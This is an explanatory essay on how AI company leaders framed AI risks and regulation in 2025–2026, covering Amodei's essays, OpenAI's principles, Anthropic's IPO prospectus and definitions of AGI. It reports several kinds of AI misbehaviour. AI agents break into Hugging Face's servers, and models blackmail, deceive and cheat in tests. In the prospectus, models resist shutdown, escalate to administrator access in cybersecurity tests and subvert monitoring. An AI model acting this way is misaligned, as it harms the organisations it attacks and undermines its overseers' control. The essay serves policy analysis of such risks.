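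The change of government best explains why OpenAI stopped asking for licences. Altman's support for regulation had won him goodwill in Washington under Biden, but it drew suspicion under Trump, when OpenAI needed federal help to build data centres quickly. The day after Trump's inauguration, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate, a data-centre project that its backers valued at up to $500 billion. Competition from DeepSeek gave Altman a respectable argument for a position that had become politically convenient. These pressures made it easier for him to abandon his proposal, but he still had a choice. Anthropic also needed investors, competed with DeepSeek and had to deal with the same White House, yet it continued to ask for binding rules.

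## 2026: company heads call for slower development

In January 2026 Amodei asked governments for limited rules that would do as little damage as possible. He expanded his demands in stages, citing new evidence each time, and by 30 November he wanted regulators to be able to stop a company from training a model. Altman had told senators in 2025 that heavy-handed prior approval would be disastrous, but he later moved partly toward Amodei's position.

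### January: a country of geniuses

Amodei published his long-delayed essay on the dangers on 26 January. It ran to 20,000 words, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks readers to imagine that they advise a government on national security. Around 2027 a new country appears, with 50 million inhabitants who are all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and who think ten times as fast as everyone else. The inhabitants stand for copies of an AI system. He thinks the adviser should worry about five things:

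1. The country may have hostile goals of its own and be able to dominate the world.
2. It may follow anyone's instructions, including those of terrorists who want to cause destruction.
3. A dictator or a rogue company may control it and use it to seize power.
4. It may trade peacefully but put huge numbers of people out of work, or concentrate wealth in a few hands.
5. It may change the world so quickly that the changes themselves are destabilising.

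Under the third heading, he placed AI companies next after authoritarian governments because the companies control data centres and expertise, and could influence millions of users. Axios reported that he found this "somewhat awkward to say". He volunteered the admission, which applied to Anthropic as much as to its rivals.

On the first danger, Amodei disagreed with both the people who dismiss it and those who think it certain. To those who say a model will simply do what its developers train it to do, he replied that models had already deceived, blackmailed and cheated in tests. Pessimists extend Altman's 2015 argument and say that training on enough tasks will inevitably teach a model to seek power. Amodei thought they were mistaking a vague story about incentives for proof. They assume that a model single-mindedly pursues one narrow goal, whereas Anthropic's researchers had found that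 models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from the text they learn from.

Amodei replaced the pessimists' argument with a more modest one. He argued that models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these will be both persistent and destructive. A model might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which it has to eliminate the other players. Developers might miss the problem in testing, because models behave differently in different circumstances. This argument needs fewer assumptions, so it is harder to refute, but it gives no way to work out how likely disaster is. Amodei wrote that misalignment had "a measurable probability of happening" but gave no estimate, saying only that humanity's odds were good if people acted decisively and carefully.

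Amodei's remedies combined voluntary measures by companies with government rules that should be "as surgical" as possible. He wanted the rules to be light because regulation can destroy economic value, often backfires, and coerces sceptics who may turn out to be right. He also thought that sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 had made a backlash inevitable by demanding extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* (Puel, 2026) reports that he then still considered it fundamentally impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies held back.

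But he also said he would change his mind about stronger rules if there were better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger", and enough detail about the danger to write rules that might work. This makes his later demands look less like a sudden reversal, although he himself decided when the evidence was good enough.

### June: the power to block a release

Less than five months later, Amodei decided that it was, at least for cyberattacks. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown that AI could disrupt banks, critical infrastructure and national security. He expected that biological dangers might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come not long after.

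Until then Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws, in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real risks. He now wanted the government to regulate the most powerful models as it regulates airliners. Qualified outsiders would test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. They would assess its risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

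This revived much of what Altman had proposed to the Senate in 2023 and had stopped asking for by 2025. But Amodei limited the power to those four risks and wanted safeguards against political favouritism. He also warned that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials more than airliners, and would then need stricter rules.

A sceptic could read the essay as an advertisement for Mythos Preview, because a model alarming enough to justify a new regulator was also an impressive product. But the law would have applied to Anthropic's own best models, and a regulator could have kept them off the market.

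### July: the agents and the staff

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the event that leaders cite most. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei later described the agents as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He wrote that milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at his own company, Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

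Pressure also came from employees. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, backed a public letter calling for restraint, Constantin reported. The letter was called "Pacing the Frontier", a phrase Amodei used in the title of his next essay. In the week before that essay appeared, Anthropic employees warned that the current course of AI could lead to human extinction, according to Puel. Chief executives have to take such warnings seriously, whatever their own views, because they depend on researchers who are scarce.

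### September: "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. The first was recursive self-improvement. In January he had estimated that AI might be one to two years away from building its successors by itself, and he now wrote that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because AI was helping to build the next models. METR later published findings that fit this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported in November that, according to METR, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. His second reason was the break-in and his fear of what a more capable swarm could do.

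He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, letting evaluators into the company. Regulators sometimes place supervisors among bank staff in a similar way. The evaluators could publish their findings independently, with limited exceptions for confidentiality and security, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*. The second step needed help from governments, because competitors who agree to slow down together may break antitrust law. The third carried the risk that a government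 would sign an agreement and secretly ignore it. Puel called the measures Anthropic took alone modest, which is fair, since letting evaluators in does not by itself slow development.

Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little, but he now believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. NDTV Profit lists four uses for the time: fixing weaknesses in how companies monitor and contain models, researching alignment, studying what happens inside models, and improving tests.

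His view of 2023 makes sense for researchers but not for governments. In June he had complained that policymakers' first steps were at least a year behind the technology, and a pause in 2023 might have given them that year. He also said in June that nobody in 2023 knew what to legislate, but a government can recruit testers and set up an agency before it knows exactly what they will have to test.

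### Rivals, the United Nations and the White House

Altman and Musk supported the essay on the day it appeared, and OpenAI then made the same commitment on evaluators. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), Altman wrote on 14 September that AI could go very badly in two ways, either because people lose control of the future to AI or because power becomes concentrated in a single person or company. He had already raised the second concern in the principles he published in April. Measures against one danger can make the other worse, since a few companies that agree on how fast everyone may develop AI would have a great deal of power.

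Other leaders saw less reason to slow down. On 15 September, Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, while Huang argued the opposite: "Run as fast as you can." Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relayed the exchange from the Guardian. Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down, and cited Meta's decision to delay one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. His example shows that a company can hold back a model without an agreement, but it doesn't address Amodei's worry about companies that choose not to. President Trump also rejected new guardrails, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios.

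On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council, the Associated Press reported. Altman asked countries to adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin. He had made many such requests to American legislators. Making one to the Council, which is responsible for international peace and security and has both the United States and China among its permanent members, framed AI as a matter for governments to settle with one another.

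Six days later Trump and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. None of the three measures limits how fast a company may develop AI, which helps explain how Nvidia could sign two weeks after Huang had told people to run. On the day of the signing, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. Amodei welcomed the accord in November because it recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

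### 30 November: Amodei's five principles

In his November essay Amodei turned from what companies might agree among themselves to what Congress should require. No one should expect self-regulation to be enough, he argued, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. His law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* set out its five principles:

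1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a frontier model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release. They would also have to report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to give them employee-like access.
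4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before it used a much more capable model to advance the next ones. An agency could extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Regulators could block any model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety.

The largest change since June is in the second principle. The June proposal would have let the government stop a company from selling a model, while this one would also let it stop the company from training the model or using it internally. This matters because a law that applied only at release would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test.

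Amodei also wanted any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under his proposal, companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through a lack of reasonable care. Both positions would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, since large companies usually want a single national standard and protection from lawsuits.

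The most original part was the speed limit, a wait during which developers could use a new model for safety and security work but not to make later models more capable. AI could not yet build its successors without people, but Amodei thought it might be able to in the near future. If each new model starts work on the next one as soon as it is ready, people have very little time to find out what they have made. In a passage quoted by Gupta in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Amodei compared the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the reaction. The limit would apply only to the newest model, so staff could presumably continue capability research with older ones.

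Anthropic adopted its own waiting period as an experiment, but set it at 14 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, said this nearly left him speechless. In September he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had understood Amodei to be offering to slow down to about 50, but now thought 85 would have been more accurate.

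Simple arithmetic supports the complaint. Häggström assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six of Anthropic's 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days, as in the legal version, would add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the year or two that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk. The legal version might therefore achieve what Amodei wants, if work that continued during the waits did not cancel the gain, but Anthropic's version would achieve only a small part of it. Amodei did call Anthropic's version a first small step and said that the company might lengthen the wait.

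The delay to pretraining was the more substantial measure. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that it had helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company also moved its most sensitive training to restricted computing clusters and delayed the full internal use of one frontier model. According to Diario TI, Amodei presented the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The measures also allowed commercial work to continue. *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, says that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier that month and had repeatedly warned investors before its listing that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests.

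Investors also found commercial news in the essay. Amodei mentioned that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own for security reasons, and that Claude had made this faster. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during the day, Mynavi News reported.

### OpenAI's two principles

Hours later Altman and Brockman proposed two principles for standards that all developers would share. The first would limit how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI suggested setting the thresholds using perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and other tests. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people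 can still monitor what the model does.

OpenAI's second principle is close to Amodei's fifth. Both companies want progress to depend on proof of safety, and both want their rivals held to the same rule so that a cautious company does not fall behind. Neither says where any threshold should be. The principle is also in tension with Altman's 2025 testimony, because a developer who must demonstrate safeguards before continuing needs somebody's approval. OpenAI did not say who would give that approval. It now asks for less enforcement than it did in 2023, when it proposed an international agency with inspectors.

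The first principle has no counterpart among Amodei's five. He wants to control how fast AI improves and what precautions go with it, but he sets no final limit on how capable it may become. Altman and Brockman doubt that even perfect alignment would be enough to keep such a system under control. If they are right, doing everything on Amodei's list well would still not be enough, and society would have to decide when to stop. NDTV Profit quotes Altman as saying this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about".

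OpenAI accepted the more radical restriction in principle, but Amodei's proposal would be much easier to turn into law. He named the authority that should act (Congress), the moments at which a company would have to assess a model, and a specific number of days. OpenAI's limit can rise as confidence in safety grows, and commercial pressure gives a company an incentive to feel confident. OpenAI's statement also does not specifically address recursive self-improvement, which was Amodei's first reason for slowing down.

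### Replies in the first days of December

Some legislators thought neither company went far enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." He and Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). According to the same article, however, Amodei's plan was more detailed and set more explicit limits than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

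Thezvi supported much of the plan on 2 December but doubted that the assessments and tests would have any effect. A company could comply with the letter of the law by writing a risk report that revealed very little, and the major developers already test their models before release. He also questioned Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause. Amodei had said that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI has great benefits, and that he believed people could build it safely. He had promised that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

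The first reason applies only to a pause that China does not join. Thezvi therefore wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. If so, his disagreement with those who want to stop is mainly about whether such an agreement is possible. If not, the case for continuing depends on his confidence that Anthropic can build AI safely and would notice in time if it could not. Thezvi found no explanation in the essay for either belief.

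## Which dangers leaders name, and to which audience

Two leaders who both call AI dangerous can have quite different disasters in mind. Each danger also suggests its own remedy, and each remedy would burden different people. If the worry is terrorists, companies should control who uses their models. If the worry is autocracies, governments should restrict chip sales, which hurts Nvidia and Chinese developers far more than OpenAI. Loss of control is probably the danger that company heads have the most to lose by naming, because the obvious remedy is to slow down their own engineers.

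In the table, "stressed" means the leader made the danger a main theme of the statement, "mentioned" means he touched on it, and "dismissed" means he argued against worrying about it. A dash does not mean the leader has never raised the danger. Several entries for autumn 2026 come from Rai's survey of recent warnings, *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman*.

| Leader | Loss of control | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Authoritarian use | Concentration of power | Mass job loss |
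|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Stressed: essay, September 2026 | Stressed: Senate, July 2023 | Stressed: essay, June 2026 | Stressed: essay, October 2024 | Stressed: essay, January 2026 | Stressed: forecast, May 2025 |
| Altman | Stressed: essay, November 2026 | – | – | Stressed: op-ed, July 2024 | Stressed: United Nations, September 2026, in Rai | Mentioned: Senate, May 2023 |
| Hassabis | – | – | Stressed: Dublin, October 2026, in Rai | – | – | – |
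| Musk | Stressed: symposium, October 2014 | Mentioned: podcast, September 2026, in Rai | – | – | – | – |
| Zuckerberg | – | – | – | – | – | Stressed: letter, July 2025 |
| Huang | Dismissed: interview, January 2026 | – | – | – | – | Dismissed: Paris, June 2025 |

Amodei has an entry in every column, partly because he publishes so much. Zuckerberg's clearest warning was about what his competitors wanted to do to workers. The columns overlap. For example, Rai lists Amodei's fear of a swarm of agents under hacking, but nobody would be directing the swarm, so it belongs just as much under loss of control.

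Altman names different dangers to different audiences. He talked to senators about jobs and disinformation, and to readers of the Washington Post about authoritarian governments. At the United Nations Security Council, he repeated his two warnings of 14 September, about loss of control and concentrated power, but this time said that countries, as well as people and companies, might impose their interests on others. His wording could apply to any country, perhaps because China has a permanent seat on the Council.

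Amodei varies his list of dangers less from one audience to another. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, he warned of misuse, economic disruption and loss of control, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. He also told new shareholders about his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and repeated his forecast for medicine.

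### How the emphasis moved

The leaders' best-known warning of 2023 was the sentence about extinction, which didn't say how AI might cause it. In 2024 and 2025 they talked more about China and about people who might misuse AI. Both subjects were easier for a company head to discuss, because someone else was to blame and the company could offer to help. In 2026 Amodei and Altman returned to loss of control, and Amodei gave self-improving AI as his first reason for slowing down.

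Before 2016, founders who feared uncontrollable AI had to argue from thought experiments, but by autumn 2026 company heads could cite AI agents that had broken into a real company's servers.

Hassabis called such incidents early warning shots when he spoke in Dublin in October. Rai reports that Hassabis thought major incidents could come as early as 2027 if companies and governments failed to improve their security, and that he wanted AI companies to copy the precautions of the biological and nuclear sectors. In August, leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft joined dozens of other organisations in an open letter on AI-enabled cyberattacks. They thought hospitals, public bodies and others with outdated software might have only months to prepare.

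The companies also have more to sell against cyberattacks than against any other danger. The letter's signatories recommended investing in AI-powered defence tools. This commercial interest does not make the advice wrong, and much of their other advice, such as fixing known software faults, would earn an AI company very little.

### Dangers that seldom come up

None of the warnings in Rai's survey is about theft of the speaker's own models or military use of them. Either subject would draw attention to the speaker's company. A chief executive who dwells on theft is admitting that the company's security may fail, and one who sells to militaries has an obvious reason not to list military use among the dangers.

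Anthropic published a prospectus in October 2026, before its initial public offering (IPO). In it, the company told investors that governments might try to steal its models, that spies might get jobs at the company under false identities, and that outsiders might pressure its staff, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anyone who stole a model could run it without the monitoring that Anthropic relies on to catch misuse.

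The military passages concern a dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. In the prospectus, Anthropic treats the dispute as a threat to its reputation and sales. The refusal is better evidence of what its leaders fear than most of their essays, because the company lost government business over it.

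Leaders also say little about smaller harms that have already happened. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, cites a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on software. He found one passing reference to overreliance in Anthropic's prospectus and none to the loss of skills. He runs a register of such harms and wants companies to report on them. His examples do not involve Anthropic's products, so they support a public register more than a longer prospectus.

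### What the probabilities measure

People who follow AI often ask each other for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI leads to the worst kind of disaster. Amodei puts his at between 10 and 25 per cent, according to Nolan, who describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade above 10 per cent, according to the website The State of AI. In 2011 Legg gave a range of 5 to 50 per cent. Hassabis gave a year but no probability in his Dublin speech, according to Rai's account.

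Rai also reports a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks. They estimated a 12 per cent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would have catastrophic results within five years, even with practical precautions.

These figures describe different events, so comparing them directly does not show who is most worried. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Amodei's botnet would therefore qualify even if nobody died. Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent was for the death of everyone, which makes it far more pessimistic than the experts' 12 per cent.

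The figures also cover different periods and rest on different conditions. Legg's range was for the year after something like human-level AI arrived, whenever that might be, and assumed that people had built it badly. Hubinger's covers a fixed period, in which such AI might not arrive at all. To get from one kind of figure to the other, one has to multiply:

*chance of extinction this decade = chance that the AI arrives this decade × chance of extinction this decade if it does*

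If someone puts the first chance on the right at 50 per cent and the second at 20 per cent, their ten-year figure is 10 per cent (leaving aside extinction caused by weaker AI). They could truthfully answer "20" to one interviewer and "10" to another.

Human choices complicate the figures in the same way. In November 2026, Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small, which can be consistent with his earlier estimate of 10 to 25 per cent. Suppose a leader puts the chance of disaster at 1 per cent if people choose well and 35 per cent if they choose badly, and thinks good and bad choices are equally likely. His overall figure is 18 per cent, and he can still say that good choices would make the risk very small.

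Nobody has observed how often such disasters happen, so all these numbers are judgements. The difference between 10 and 25 per cent means little, but a speaker who gives a figure of that size does not think the danger is negligible.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Investors can sue over errors in a share prospectus. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would handle the risk that "we might cause the end of civilization". Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains the prospectus, with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October.

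Risks fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in the filing by Musk's SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic used 69,800 words on risk, while Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012, used 15,600. Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, had the second-highest count in that comparison, at 50,400. Few people expect quantum computers to cause a catastrophe, so the length of a company's risk section is poor evidence that its leaders fear one.

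The most quoted phrase from Anthropic's IPO filing is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it, turn it into a weapon or let it act with great autonomy. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* quotes the filing as saying that people have raised this concern "both within our organization" and outside it, among researchers, regulators and others in the industry. Anthropic thus told investors about the concern without quite saying that the company shares it.

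Anthropic was more direct about how models behave, warning that they might "resist shutdown" and even use blackmail to stay in operation. IBTimes UK took the warning to be about future systems, but Mills understood Anthropic to mean that models, including its own, had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Mills's reading fits the blackmail test that Amodei described in 2025.

Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, made itself an administrator, collected more credentials and reached somebody's personal information. The company said it found no sign that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also reported cases in which models "manipulate or subvert" monitoring, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with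 prospectus filing* (2026). Nolan adds that if models get better at concealing their objectives, Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a flaw in one model could pass to its successors and grow worse with each version. Carpenter (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO statement*, quotes the company's admission that it might not notice a large acceleration in its own progress "until after it has occurred". But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets self-improvement as the core of the business plan, since Anthropic also says it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. Investors are therefore told that their money is at risk whether or not AI takes over the work of building AI.

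Most of these passages end with the harm to Anthropic. In a typical one, models develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and this "could adversely affect our business". Carpenter found such understatement comic, but risk factors are normally written this way because a prospectus is supposed to tell buyers how they could lose money. Anthropic did give an idea of the scale in one passage, warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

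The founders' letter in the same document has a very different tone. The founders write that "to build AI is to harness cognition itself", and that anything so powerful can do ill as well as good. They say their company exists largely to help the world enjoy the benefits and avoid the dangers. In a passage that Anthropic chose for its IPO website, they promise that AI, if people manage it well, will bring faster science, more economic growth and cures for major diseases. The founders present Anthropic as part of the solution, but NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* summarises the company's warning in the risk section that it cannot guarantee that its safeguards will work or that it will recognise a model too dangerous to release.

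### How much the filing proves

Sceptics can attribute all 93 pages to legal caution rather than fear at Anthropic. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The rules on omissions give companies a reason to over-warn, and clear warnings can also help defeat a lawsuit over an optimistic forecast in the same document. According to Chakravorti, Anthropic also told investors that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Its chief executive had made such statements for years, so the company could hardly have left out the risk of extinction.

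The State of AI argued before the filing that it would be a real test for Anthropic. For five years, the site said, the company could discuss existential risk with very few repercussions, and doing so set it apart from its competitors. The filing would require its officers and directors to sign a description of the danger, and some of the world's largest banks to vouch for it.

That argument holds for Anthropic's disclosures about break-ins by its models, because investors who sued could check those disclosures against the company's records. They are the most valuable disclosures in the document. The extinction warning is a forecast, so including it is weak evidence of whether the directors are sincere.

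Thezvi thinks Anthropic said too little in its prospectus. In his reading, the company wanted credit for a great mission but also wanted to sound like a normal company, so it mentioned existential risk briefly, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. Five weeks after the filing, Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for other companies. The delay contradicts his prediction, at least for six weeks, but supports his view that the prospectus understated what the company would give up for safety.

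Investors bought the shares despite the warnings, and the price closed 17 per cent above the offer price on the first day. They may still have believed the warnings. Thezvi pointed out that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone, so the risk of extinction gives even an investor who takes it seriously no financial reason to prefer one to the other.

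## How leaders define AGI and superintelligence

Company heads often mean different things by AGI, and some have changed what they mean. The communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that people in organisations often have good reasons to be unclear, and called this strategic ambiguity. A vague goal lets people who disagree work together and makes it easier for the organisation to change course. Ambiguity also protects people who are already trusted or powerful, since listeners fill the gaps with what they already think of the speaker. *They are always ambiguous when they don't know* (2023) adds that ambiguous statements are easier to deny.

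AGI would be hard to define even for someone with nothing to gain from the definition. Brock (2026) reports in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that before Legg co-founded DeepMind, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter collected some 70 definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed. A vague definition is therefore weak evidence that a leader is being calculating. Speakers who are honestly uncertain can usually say which part they are unsure about, and they change their wording when they learn something. Suspicion is more reasonable if they become precise only when money depends on it, or if they change the meaning whenever the old one would put them at a disadvantage.

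### The competing definitions

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition describes what a system does, people can apply it without deciding whether the system thinks. But OpenAI didn't say whether "most" is measured by jobs, hours or wages. A system that outperformed people at every desk job but couldn't do physical work, such as lifting a patient, might meet the definition if measured by wages in a rich country but not by hours worked worldwide.

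In 2023, Legg and other researchers at Google DeepMind tried to define AGI more exactly in a paper called "Levels of AGI". They rated how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A "competent" AGI would match at least the median skilled adult at most mental tasks. Higher levels required it to beat 90 per cent, 99 per cent and finally all people, and only the last counted as "superintelligence". They classed ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", the lowest level, so on their scale a weak form of AGI already existed.

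In 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had its own scale of five levels: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organisations. A scale like this lets a company report progress without having to declare that AGI has arrived.

Musk used a simpler standard, predicting in April 2024 that AI would be "smarter than any one human" by about the end of 2025. Researchers told Axios for *AI's flawed human yardstick* (2024) that "smart" has no accepted definition, and one pointed out that a calculator already beats people at arithmetic. Without an accepted definition, nobody can say for certain whether Musk's forecast failed.

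Amodei avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and associates it with science fiction. He instead describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than Nobel Prize winners, can use a computer as a remote worker would, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Outsiders could check most of these conditions separately, which makes his definition more useful than Musk's.

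OpenAI described superintelligence in 2023 as systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI", a definition that depends on what AGI means. Two leaders have since qualified the term. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence", which he announced at Microsoft in November 2025, is very advanced AI that always serves people and has limits on its autonomy. Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" is for individuals to use towards their own goals. These adjectives describe how the speaker hopes the system will behave and whom it will benefit, but not how capable it is. Suleyman's term also assumes success at the hardest part, keeping the system under human control, because a system that escaped control would by definition not be humanist.

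### The clause in Microsoft's contract

For several years, a great deal of money depended on the definition of AGI. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only "pre-AGI technologies" to it. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026), *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI alone could decide when it had achieved AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that this gave OpenAI possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried about a premature declaration. The newsletter enlightenedspectator points out that whoever controlled OpenAI's board held this power, so it was also at stake when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

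In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a much more concrete test in 2023. According to Willison's account of that report, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit test as an addition to the requirement that the systems outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. Either version protected Microsoft for years, because OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

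The profit test has little to do with intelligence. A company might earn $100 billion from a product that nobody would call AGI, and a highly intelligent system might earn much less if rivals sold something similar cheaply. OpenAI had given an investor a precise definition while leaving its public one open, which looks like strategic ambiguity. A more innocent explanation is that contracts need terms a court can apply, and profits are easier to measure than abilities.

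In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Verification would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. It would also end Microsoft's access to confidential research methods, which would otherwise expire in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032, even after AGI. Microsoft also became free to pursue AGI independently, and Suleyman announced his humanist version of it the following month.

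Microsoft and OpenAI amended their contract again on 27 April 2026, before any panel had to rule. Microsoft said that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder also reported its removal.

The OpenAI Charter's promise to help a rival that comes close to AGI first still depends on how AGI is defined. Without an agreed threshold, it would be hard for a rival to show that it was close, or for critics to show that OpenAI had broken its promise.

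### Altman's changing view of AGI

In February 2023, OpenAI said that AGI could transform the world and that it would treat the risks as existential. At Davos in January 2024, Altman said that AGI would change the world much less than people think. That December, he told a New York Times conference that AGI would arrive sooner than most people expected and matter much less. He added that many of the safety concerns would not arise when AGI was reached, because superintelligence was still a long way beyond it.

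A month later, Altman wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI as people had traditionally understood it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had also dropped the idea that AGI would arrive in a single dramatic moment and begun to call it a continuous process. In August 2025, Altman told CNBC that AGI was not a very useful term because everyone defined it differently. He published new principles for OpenAI in April 2026, and TechRadar noted that they mentioned AGI only in passing, although OpenAI was founded to achieve it for everyone's benefit. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift from AGI towards the question of who holds power.

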